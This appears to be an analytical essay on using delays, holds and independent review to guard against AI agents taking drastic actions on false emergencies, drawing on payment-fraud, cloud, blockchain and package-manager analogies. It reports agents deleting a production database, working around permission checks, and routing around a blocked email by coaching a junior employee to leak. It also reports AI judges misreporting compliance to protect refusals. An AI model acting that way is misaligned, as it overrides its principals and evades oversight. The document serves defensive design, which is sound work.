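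Models may still have internal states that work somewhat like moods. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) describes a trading simulation in which researchers directly altered an agent's internal state while another party asked it to push up a price. States linked to loss or blame made the agent more vigilant, and states linked to gain or credit made it go along with the request more often. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that positive emotions made that model more impulsive and negative ones made it more cautious.

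Fear hurried Lily into paying, but a negative state may have the opposite effect on a model. However, in one reply under the loss state, the trading agent resolved to stop all trading and report the request to the authorities, which would be a drastic action if the evidence were false. Neither source reports that these states weaken with time. Clearing the agent's memory might remove such a state, but software can do that immediately, without a cooling-off period.

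A second decision could help for a different reason, which is that models do not always respond to the same situation in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that an agent takes a drastic action. If it may act only when two separate decisions both favor acting, and the decisions are independent, the chance falls to

*p*²

Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the training run in 65 percent of attempts, so requiring two independent decisions to interfere would reduce this to 42 percent. For GPT-5.5, the rate would fall from 35 to 12 percent. Real decisions would not be fully independent, because both would rest on the same evidence, and an agent that can see its earlier reasoning may follow it. The 20 attempts also differed partly because the auditor improvised. The rule would also suppress justified alarms, so an agent that correctly raises one 90 percent of the time would do so only 81 percent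 of the time.

The closest experiment on reconsideration suggests that asking a model to double-check its answers corrects only some of its mistakes. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, gave seven models exam questions and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They then asked the model up to three times to double-check its answer, without suggesting another one. Depending on the model, this changed 3 to 40 percent of the wrong answers and 0 to 21 percent of the right ones.

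That request came immediately, and exam questions differ greatly from a claimed emergency. None of the experiments described here made an agent wait a set time before taking a drastic action, so any estimate of the effect of such a delay is an inference.

### Urgent wording and high stakes

Urgent wording affects models as well as people, though not always for the worse. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that it made nearly all the models tested give shorter answers. Llama-70B wrote 6 to 10 percent less on three sets of questions, with little change in accuracy.

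Agents also seem to respond more to urgent wording than to how much time is left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared two groups of agents in negotiations with real deadlines. One group saw a countdown at every turn, and the other saw only a reminder to act urgently. The agents with the reminder closed more deals, although it did not tell them how much time was left. An attacker can therefore make an agent hurry without setting a believable deadline.

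But more forceful language does not always work better. When Basta and colleagues used simulated users to dispute the answers of seven models, the first challenge was nearly always the most likely to succeed. The two GPT-6 models gave in less often when the wording was stronger. Citing a textbook the models could not check had more effect, making five of the seven more likely to give in.

Claims about consequences also affect how agents behave. *MemeEconomy* (2026), a study of whether agents trade ethics for survival, separated the parts of a prompt meant to make agents desperate. A higher points target alone shifted the behavior of three models by an average of 9 percentage points. Adding a threat to remove agents that missed the target raised the shift to 29 percentage points, and an invented history of losing did not increase it further. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested eight kinds of pressure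 on agents that might block an outcome to preserve themselves. Lowering the stakes reduced this blocking more than lowering any other pressure.

Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an assistant that acts without waiting for a request needs an "activation gate", which weighs a situation against the agent's commitments, authority and uncertainty. The agent may then act, ask, keep watching, wait or do nothing. An attacker can target the gate by inflating urgency, which can lower the threshold for acting. In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant puts a critical warning at work ahead of family messages about a school event. If the messages reported that a child was on the way to the hospital, they would come first. Anyone who can fake such a message can therefore change the agent's priorities.

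Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical. The two experiments on stakes are consistent with it, but they tested threats to the agent's own survival and rewards, not false reports of danger to other people. If stakes have the same effect in such reports, removing words like "urgent" from incoming messages would give little protection. A calm report that a colleague is about to poison the water supply could influence an agent more than a long message written in capital letters.

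### Finding something new to go on

Time helps an agent learn more only if someone uses it to look for information in places the attacker does not control. An agent that spends three days reading forged memos may end up more confident, like the investor who sees fake profits after a small first payment.

More time can also bring more reasons to act. In the scenario about the safety claim, Claude Opus 4.5 at first accepted management's decision. After the launch, the resignation and the missing files, it suspected a cover-up and tried to email outside auditors. A waiting period that ended before the resignation would have appeared to work.

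Agents do much better when they can check a trustworthy fact. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues put the same seven models in charge of customer accounts. The models were allowed to change an email address only after a system message confirmed that the customer had passed an identity check. Users without that confirmation claimed authority, cited sources or repeated their demands. Five of the models made no unauthorized changes in 960 such conversations each, and they carried out at least 98 percent of the verified requests.

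One of those five, GPT-6 Luna, had sometimes abandoned correct answers under pressure in the exam experiment. In this test, the rule about accounts was simple, and the confirmation came from a system the user could not imitate. Very few claimed emergencies come with a rule or confirmation that clear. The weakest model, Ministral 3B, made an unverified change in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those changes followed a claim of authority.

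Telling an agent to be more skeptical is a poor substitute for giving it something to check. To measure whether a model can tell good challenges from bad ones, Basta and colleagues used

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of cases in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and *F* is the share in which it gives in to a user who is wrong. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model scores zero if it gives in equally often to both kinds of user, regardless of how often that is.

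In one test, the researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to change an answer only if the new claim survived a re-check. When a user who claimed authority was wrong, the model gave in 11 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent without the instruction. But when the user was right, it accepted the correction only 38 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent. The formula gives this a score of about 0.9, while the GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 without the instruction. The same instruction made GPT-6 Luna less likely to change its answers but no better at telling right claims from wrong ones. An agent with such an instruction might ignore more real emergencies as well as more false ones.

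### Who does the checking

A check by someone outside the conversation is the part of the method that carries over best, because it does not require the agent to change its mind. But the reviewer needs information the agent lacks, as when a bank can see that the recipient's account opened last week.

A second AI model that reads the same messages has no such advantage, and it may share the agent's reasons for acting. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 86 percent of attempts when the prompt warned that answering no would help train future models not to refuse. It answered wrongly in 17 percent when the prompt warned that answering yes would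 do so.

Giving the judges the option to decline reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Mythos Preview still gave the wrong answer 4 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 27 percent. Without that option, models from other developers were wrong 1 to 14 percent of the time, far less often than Claude models. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to favor, so the comparison does not show that other developers' models are better judges in general. A reviewer that shares the agent's values may approve a drastic action because it would have done the same.

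Adding reviewers may not solve the problem either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No program could do both on the test set, which had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

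Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those built by a single agent. Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program for harm, and more likely to ignore or explain away the harm they found. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. The most reliable approach combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for safety and had the authority to change anything.

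Those teams did too little about a danger, while an agent that takes a drastic action may be overreacting, so the lesson for reviewers is indirect. But the same habit of relying on others could do harm in both cases. If three agents must approve deleting a database, each may assume that another has checked whether the emergency is real.

Human reviewers can fall into approving requests out of habit. None of these studies of agents measured how carefully people read the requests they approve, but users of the mock banking app had apparently stopped heeding its behavioral warnings by the third payment. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests from an agent every day has far more opportunity to form a similar habit.

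### An agent that can skip the wait

A built-in delay makes an attack less rewarding only if the agent cannot skip it. A pharmacist being robbed has no code to open a time-delay safe early, but an agent with broad access to a computer system may be able to find a way around its delay.

AI agents sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, though that could still mean almost 100 in every million. The model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. It also accepted claims of authorization that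 it could not verify somewhat more readily than another recent model, Claude Opus 5. If an agent can end a delay whenever it believes it has been authorized to, an attacker could get past the delay by falsely claiming that authorization.

The wait might even encourage workarounds. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure that comes from a prompt, such as a fictional emergency, from pressure that builds as an agent works. The second kind grows when following the rules becomes burdensome, slow or impossible. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) adds that it accumulates as resources run out or the stakes rise. An agent is under this second kind of pressure if it believes people will die on Wednesday and its only permitted action is on hold until Thursday.

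An agent may then look for a route that the delay does not cover, much as fraudsters switched to payments that British banks could not hold. When the company's systems blocked Claude Opus 4.5's email to the outside auditors, the agent turned to Jenny, a hesitant junior researcher. It gave her evidence and told her which outside channels a person could use. Later it helped her word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies. It also warned her that she could lose her job and said it would not ask her to act. A delay on emails would not have stopped the agent from working through Jenny.

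### How far the comparison can be trusted

The best argument for the comparison is that a scam victim and a deceived agent can fail in the same way, by acting on a story from someone who benefits if the action becomes final before anyone else hears about it. Claude Opus 4 sent its emails about the drug company before the user could step in, and even a short hold with an alert would have given the user a chance to stop them. Waiting may also be easier to impose on an agent than on a person, because an agent loses no personal time and doesn't have to worry about offending a salesman. On this view, the agent's lack of feelings hardly matters, because payment holds never relied only on the customer calming down.

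The comparison with people is misleading if it suggests that an agent will use the delay as a person would. A company that makes an agent wait 24 hours before deleting files might assume the agent has reconsidered the decision, when only time has passed. Attackers can also reach more targets. A fraudster who spends hours coaching one victim has to choose targets carefully, but software can send the same false emergency to thousands of agents and return when the delay ends. If an agent has no good reason to lock out users, removing its ability to do so protects them better than any delay.

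Delays can also do harm in real emergencies. *MortalMATH* (2026) gave models a math problem from a user who was also in danger, for example because a parachute had failed. Some models took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, which the study calls actively dangerous. A delay limited to drastic actions would not hold back advice to that user, but it could keep an agent from cutting off an intruder who is deleting files until four days or even an hour had passed, which would be far too long.

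The evidence supports borrowing from the payment hold much more than from the cooling-off period. But a bank that holds a payment can normally call the customer safely, whereas an agent's user may be the wrongdoer. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favor of letting AI systems report misconduct, imagines an agent that finds its user has switched off security alerts and set up an unexplained way to send data out of the company. The agent reports the evidence through the company's internal channel without telling the user. If a hold on that report automatically alerted the user, a guilty user would have time to destroy the evidence.

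## How a delay on an AI agent's drastic actions could work

Software companies already delay some irreversible actions, no matter who requests them. The four examples in the table come from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business; Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from the hosting company Railway; *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020), a study of blockchain finance; and *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of the tools that install software.

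| What has to wait | How long | Who can cancel it or skip the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an encryption key at AWS | 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default | Authorized staff can cancel until the wait ends, but nobody can cut it below 7 days |
| Deleting a storage volume at Railway | 48 hours | The customer can undo the deletion |
| Changing the code of Maker, a blockchain lending system | 24 hours, from February 2020 | Whoever the system's code gives that power |
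| Updating software through GitHub's Dependabot tool | 3 days after publication, by default | The project can change or switch off the wait, and security fixes skip it |

Encrypted data is unreadable without its key, so deleting the key in effect destroys the data. The wait at AWS also lets the owner find out whether anyone still needs the key, because the key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. An alarm can warn the owner if a person or program tries to use it. For example, a forgotten payroll program that runs once a month would fail during a 30-day wait, while the owner could still cancel the deletion, but a 7-day wait might end before the program ran.

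Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* also sets a default wait of 30 days, and suggests first disabling the key for long enough to cover any process that might need it. If a process runs every quarter, the key should stay disabled until that process has finished successfully without it. Google Cloud and AWS both let an organization enforce a minimum wait, so a hurried employee cannot choose the shortest period on offer. Their documentation gives no figures on how many mistaken deletions the wait has prevented.

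### The deleted PocketOS database

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but it carried out the same command immediately when a program sent it. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent sent that command and deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6.

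According to Abdelwahab, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found an access token on the user's computer. The token, which works like a password for programs, gave access to the whole account, far more than the task required.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Within days, Railway had extended its existing 48-hour delay to commands from programs. The agent had not needed to get around the delay, because it didn't cover the command the agent used. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups, because the agent's command had made those appear to vanish too.

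The new delay covers the deletion of a storage volume, but not cases where an agent empties a database and leaves the volume in place. A small business that emptied its database by accident asked for help on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. It was told that its case was very different from the PocketOS case, where Railway's own system had deleted the volume. In another thread, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, Railway told denseflux that it could not restore data after actions by users, including those an agent takes on their behalf. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes all its backups, so a customer needs a separate copy elsewhere.

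### Time locks and new software

A blockchain is a shared record that no single company controls, and programs stored on it can hold and move money automatically. A *time lock* makes people wait between approving a change to such a program and putting it into effect. On 7 February 2020, researchers told the team behind Maker that an attacker could exploit its process for approving changes. Two weeks later, Maker switched on a 24-hour delay. This reduced the danger because people could see a harmful change before it took effect, but someone still had to be watching and able to respond. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reviewed the safeguards of 48 blockchain organizations and found a new class of attack that the organizations would need to patch their code to withstand.

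Drift, a financial system on the Solana blockchain, had no time lock when an attacker took it over in 2026. According to the security firm QuillAudits, Drift had switched on 27 March to a council in which any two of five members could approve a change, and had set the delay to zero. BlockSec, another security firm, reports that the attacker misled two members into signing approvals in advance, then later used them to seize control in two rapid transactions. The attacker stole about $280 million, Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported on 2 April. The signatures were genuine, but a one-day lock would have given Drift a chance to notice the takeover before it took effect.

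Waiting periods for new software have the best evidence of a benefit. Developers build programs partly from *packages*, pieces of code that other people publish online. An attacker who steals a publisher's login can release a malicious version, and automatic tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. In March 2026 an attacker did this to axios, a very widely used package, releasing malicious versions on both of its main branches within 39 minutes. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the malicious versions were withdrawn within hours, so a project that waited a few days to install new versions would probably have avoided them.

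The developer William Woodruff examined ten attacks of this kind and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. But these attacks targeted projects that mostly did not wait, and an attacker who expects a week's delay can write code that behaves normally for two weeks. The wait also helps only if someone, largely security researchers, inspects the package in the meantime. *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, by Sonatype, a company that sells software security, rejects the idea that open-source software simply moves too fast.

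In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects. Of the general delays these projects set, 64 percent were seven days long, and few projects used the more detailed options. The study measured adoption, not whether the delays prevented attacks. One project had mistyped the name of the setting, so its file appeared to impose a four-day wait but delayed nothing, which is a reason to test that a delay works before relying on it.

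### A rule for drastic actions

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers. At 2 a.m., a rival posing as the head of security sends it a message claiming that an intruder is copying the customer database and that only deleting the database will stop the theft. A hold modeled on the UK banks' procedure could protect the company even if the agent believes the lie.

The company would first decide which actions to hold, according to how far people could undo them:

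| Can people undo the action? | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, quickly and completely | Moving a file, or deleting one that has a safe copy | The agent goes ahead |
| Yes, but it does harm in the meantime | Suspending an account, or taking a server offline | The agent goes ahead within set limits, and a person hears about it at once |
| No | Deleting the only copy of a database, leaking confidential files, or reporting someone to the police | The action waits |

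The delay should apply to any action the company has not classified. A list of forbidden commands would be too crude, because the same command can delete a temporary file or the settings that keep a system running.

The company can also make some actions easier to undo. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) proposes *reversible execution*, in which the system saves a copy of whatever a destructive command is about to change. The agent could then delete many files without waiting, as long as it cannot access the copies. Saving a copy does not help with a leaked document or an accusation, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

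European law may push companies towards the same preparation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a provider's basic task is to list every external action its agent can take, along with the data, systems and people involved. That list would also show which actions need a hold. The paper is a legal analysis and does not test a safeguard. The law also leaves much open, since the EU's AI Act does not define an agent and, by early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

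The hold has to be outside the agent's control. In Fokou's design, the AI model can only propose actions, and a separate program that the model cannot change decides whether to carry them out. To test the design, Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and sent 280 hostile test cases straight to the separate program. It blocked 98.9 percent of them, all but about three, with no false positives. A stricter setting blocked them all. This is good evidence for separating the two parts, but the test measured blocking, not rollback or a timed hold.

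The delay must cover every route to a drastic action, including old programs and tokens left on a laptop. It must also start at a time that neither the agent nor an attacker can set. For one type of package, Dependabot counts its waiting period from the date on a version's label rather than the release date, so a version released yesterday with a label dated 100 days ago passes a seven-day wait.

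Many AI systems have no working way to be stopped. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, analyzed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where someone could in principle have stopped an AI agent, they usually lacked the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the result suggests that companies need to build a hold before an incident occurs.

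The system should notify a named person as soon as the hold begins. Google Cloud offers a similar notice when someone schedules the destruction of a stored secret, such as a password, so that staff on call can restore it. The notice should name one person because people often leave a problem to someone else. Perez describes a man who was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes in February 2026. Riders passed him, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them, and he later died.

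In the example, the notice should go to the engineer on call, or to a deputy if the engineer does not answer. It should give the exact action, the agent's reason, where that reason came from, and when the hold ends. If the evidence points to the engineer, the notice must go to someone else. An approval should cover only this deletion and expire soon, because Drift's attacker exploited approvals that people had signed earlier without understanding them.

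Harmless work should continue during the hold. The agent could keep answering customers, save evidence of the supposed theft and make an extra copy of the database. But it should not be able to pass the deletion to another agent or pressure a junior employee into doing it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a similar restriction for military AI agents. An agent that misses a scheduled check-in with its operator may take only reversible actions until contact resumes.

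The reviewer then has to check the claim through a channel the sender does not control. For example, the engineer could call the head of security on a number from the staff directory and look at server logs that neither the agent nor the sender can edit.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, explains why strong evidence of one kind should not make up for a missing check. For example, a system might give up to 25 points for each of four signals and allow any action that scores at least 70. If a message looks authentic, resembles a known attack and makes the agent very confident, the action scores 75 and is allowed without independent confirmation. Lavi would instead require every condition to be met. If confirmation is missing, the system has to wait, ask for more information or pass the decision to a person. Lavi proves that a scoring system can guarantee this only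 if a missing condition always blocks the action. The paper applies the idea to a hypothetical account suspension, without an experiment, and leaves the choice of conditions to whoever builds the system.

Finally, the company must decide in advance what happens when the delay ends. At AWS and Railway, the deletion goes ahead unless someone cancels it, which makes sense when the owner requested it. An agent's drastic action should normally lapse unless a person approves it, because the owner may not know about the request. The agent could resubmit the request with new evidence, but repeating the same message should not restart the process.

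Lawmakers have given little guidance on this last step. The AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found only seven with binding rules on stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold prevents harm when the action is mistaken and causes a loss when the action was right. Let *p* be the chance that the action is mistaken, *q* the chance that review catches the mistake, *H* the harm that this avoids, and *L* the loss from waiting when the action was right. The hold pays when

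*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Suppose *q* is 0.8, *H* is 100 and *L* is 200, so that delaying a justified action does twice as much harm as making a mistake. The hold reduces expected harm when *p* is above 200 / 280, or about 0.71. If *p* is 0.95, the hold on average prevents 76 units of harm and causes 10. If *p* is 0.2, it prevents 16 and causes 160.

For most proposals to delete a production database in response to a message, *p* will probably be closer to 0.95, because real emergencies that require this are so rare. For example, one might arise in every 10,000 tasks. If the agent recognizes nine out of ten of these emergencies but also sees one by mistake in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, it would propose about ten mistaken deletions and 0.9 justified ones per 10,000 tasks, which makes *p* about 0.92. The rarity that causes so many false alarms for banks favors a hold here,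 because the rare event is now the one that justifies acting.

But if an agent guards a network and one in every 100 of its tasks involves a real attack, the same error rates would lead it to propose about 90 justified actions and ten mistaken ones in 10,000 tasks. That makes *p* about 0.1, and the hold would do more harm than good. A company should therefore estimate *p* separately for each action and each job. It also has to allow for attackers, who can send false emergencies to an agent that would otherwise see very few.

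The length of the hold affects both sides of the comparison. More time gives the reviewer a better chance of catching a mistake, but it also makes the wait more costly if the emergency is real. In the table, *H* is still 100, and the values of *q* and *L* are illustrative:

| Length of hold | *q* | *L* | Average gain if *p* = 0.95 | Average gain if *p* = 0.5 | Average gain if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
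| 15 minutes | 0.4 | 10 | 37.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 0.7 | 40 | 64.5 | 15 | −18 |
| 24 hours | 0.8 | 200 | 66 | −60 | −144 |

With these numbers, a one-hour hold brings nearly all the benefit of a one-day hold when the action is probably mistaken, and does far less damage when it is not. A company might therefore gain more by paying someone to answer quickly at night than by lengthening the hold. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and the chance that the reviewer refuses a justified action, so a real hold would be worthwhile only if its benefit were somewhat above the formula's break-even point.

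### Real emergencies

If the intruder is real, the delay could give them time to copy everything. Consumer law lets buyers waive the cooling-off period for urgent purchases, but an agent that could waive the delay by itself would do so in response to the rival's false emergency.

An emergency route can instead alert people at once and let the agent take protective steps that someone can reverse. In the example, the agent could disconnect the database from the internet. That would stop a real theft as well as deletion would, and the company could reconnect it in the morning. The two routes compare as follows:

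| | The agent may act at once | The agent alerts people at once |
|---|---|---|
| The theft is real and the engineer answers | The agent deletes the database immediately | The agent disconnects it, and the engineer decides what else to do |
| The theft is real and nobody answers | The agent deletes the database immediately | The database stays offline until someone responds |
| The message is false | The company loses its database | The company loses some hours of service at most |

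The alert can also make the hold worthwhile at a lower *p*. If a quick answer cuts the loss from waiting from 200 to 10 and *q* stays at 0.8, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.71 to 0.11, so the hold would be worthwhile even in the case where *p* is 0.2. Letting the agent act avoids all of *L* but gives up all the protection against mistakes.

Emergency powers have been used similarly outside AI. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) lists a case in which a seven-member emergency group destroyed hijacked digital tokens and issued replacements to accounts that the organization controlled. The group could act quickly, but the power belonged to several people rather than to a program that reacted to a message.

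Some exemptions can safely be automatic if they rest on a fact that the attacker cannot easily fake. Hex, a package tool for the Elixir programming language, lifts its waiting period when the version a project already uses carries a security warning, so a package's publisher cannot skip the wait just by calling an update urgent. At the security company Semgrep, by contrast, developers may exempt a package themselves. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) defends this by arguing that the wait is a safe default rather than a rigid control. That may suit a developer who knows why the new version is needed, but it would work poorly for an agent that has just read a forged message.

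In some emergencies, nobody can answer in time and no reversible step would help. The owner can authorize the agent in advance to take one specific action in those conditions, such as wiping a stolen laptop after a tracking system confirms the theft. The owner accepts some risk of a mistake, but makes that decision calmly beforehand, and an attacker would have to fake the confirmation as well as the message. In emergencies the owner did not foresee, the rule will sometimes stop the agent from doing the right thing.

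### Slow reviewers

A hold achieves little if nobody looks at the request before it ends. *SoK* (2022) examined 183 blockchain finance systems that had suffered attacks or similar incidents, and found that 87 had a way to pause in an emergency. The pause had limited value because many systems did not detect abnormal activity as it happened. A hold on an agent's drastic actions avoids part of this problem because the type of action triggers it, so nobody has to notice an attack first, though someone still has to judge the request.

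People cannot supervise an agent by watching it work. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Most of the files would have been gone before a person had read the first alert. The hold has to come before the action, so that the agent cannot carry on while it waits for a person's answer.

If nobody answers by the deadline, whether the request should lapse or go ahead depends on how harmful and how likely each error is. Suppose again that a mistaken action does harm of 100. Taking a justified action late loses 20, and never taking it loses 200. Letting the request lapse avoids the harm of 100 if the action was mistaken, but adds 180 to the loss if it was justified. Lapsing is therefore better when *p*, the probability that the action is mistaken, is above 180 / 280, or about 0.64.

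If *p* is lower, the company should pass the request to a second person before the deadline, and then perhaps to an outside security service. It could also let the action go ahead when the delay expires, but anyone who knew this could plant a false emergency at the start of a long weekend. A company that can't find anyone to answer at night has good reason not to give the agent the power to delete its database.

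Reviewers may also approve requests out of habit, as bank customers learn to click past warnings. Holding only irreversible actions keeps the number of requests down. If the agent still sends dozens of requests a day, the company should make more of those actions reversible or stop letting the agent take them.

### Actions in small steps

A hold on large deletions would not stop an agent that deletes a database one record at a time. An agent could do this without trying to evade the rule, because agents ordinarily divide a task into steps, and each step may look harmless.

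Sahoo's answer is an *irreversibility budget*. The system gives every action a score from 0, for something easy to undo, to 1. It adds the scores as the agent works, and the agent must stop for human approval when

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ ≥ *B*

Here each *s* is one action's score and *B* is the budget. If deleting a file scores 0.01 and the budget is 1, the agent has to stop after 100 files. At the speed Fadilpašić reported, it would reach that limit in about a fifth of a second, after deleting 100 files instead of 48,000.

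Several agents could still split a harmful task among themselves, so Sahoo adds a limit for the group. In an invented mission with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5, which would allow 40 in total, but the group's limit is 25. Sahoo also wants agents to submit their planned actions with the expected total, so that a reviewer could see the whole plan before the first step. The proposal is supported only by this invented mission, so there is no evidence yet that people can choose sensible scores.

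Scoring actions against a budget would be hard, because several actions can do more harm together than the sum of their individual effects. Deleting either the original or the backup does little damage while the other exists, but deleting both destroys the data. The program that controls the hold, not the agent, therefore has to score the second deletion by what remains. The budget should also refill only when a person approves it. If it refilled every midnight, a patient attacker could spread the deletions over several days, much as a fraudster can spread transfers under Singapore's 24-hour limit.

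### Attackers who trigger holds

An attacker may trigger holds deliberately to disrupt a company's work. A rival who cannot get a database deleted might settle for freezing the company's agent for a day or keeping its engineers busy with false alarms. If each alert takes five minutes to check, 200 false emergencies would use up almost 17 hours of staff time, and staff could easily miss a genuine alert among them.

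Perez describes the same problem with the escalator button. Anyone can press it without permission, even for no good reason, and a sudden stop can injure riders. In Sahoo's imagined mission, an enemy feeds false data to the drones. Three of them accept it and one does not fully carry out a correction, so the safeguards restrict all eight drones to reversible actions for about five minutes. Sahoo presents this as the system working, but the restriction might also suit an enemy who wanted to interrupt the surveillance.

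Holding only the action, while the agent keeps working, removes much of the reward for triggering a hold. In the example, the rival's message would delay a deletion that the company never wanted, and the agent would go on serving customers. The system can also combine repeated claims from the same source into one alert, so that 200 copies of a message take no more time to check than one. It should not discard the repeats automatically, because a real attack could produce many similar warnings.

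Protective steps need limits too. AWS disables a key as soon as someone schedules its deletion, so an agent that falls for a false message could cause an outage without destroying any data. Disconnecting the database could do the same. A company that loses a lot of money for every hour offline might let the agent disconnect the database once, for 15 minutes, and require a person to extend that. An attacker could still cause a short interruption, and the company would have to decide whether protection against a real intruder justifies that risk.
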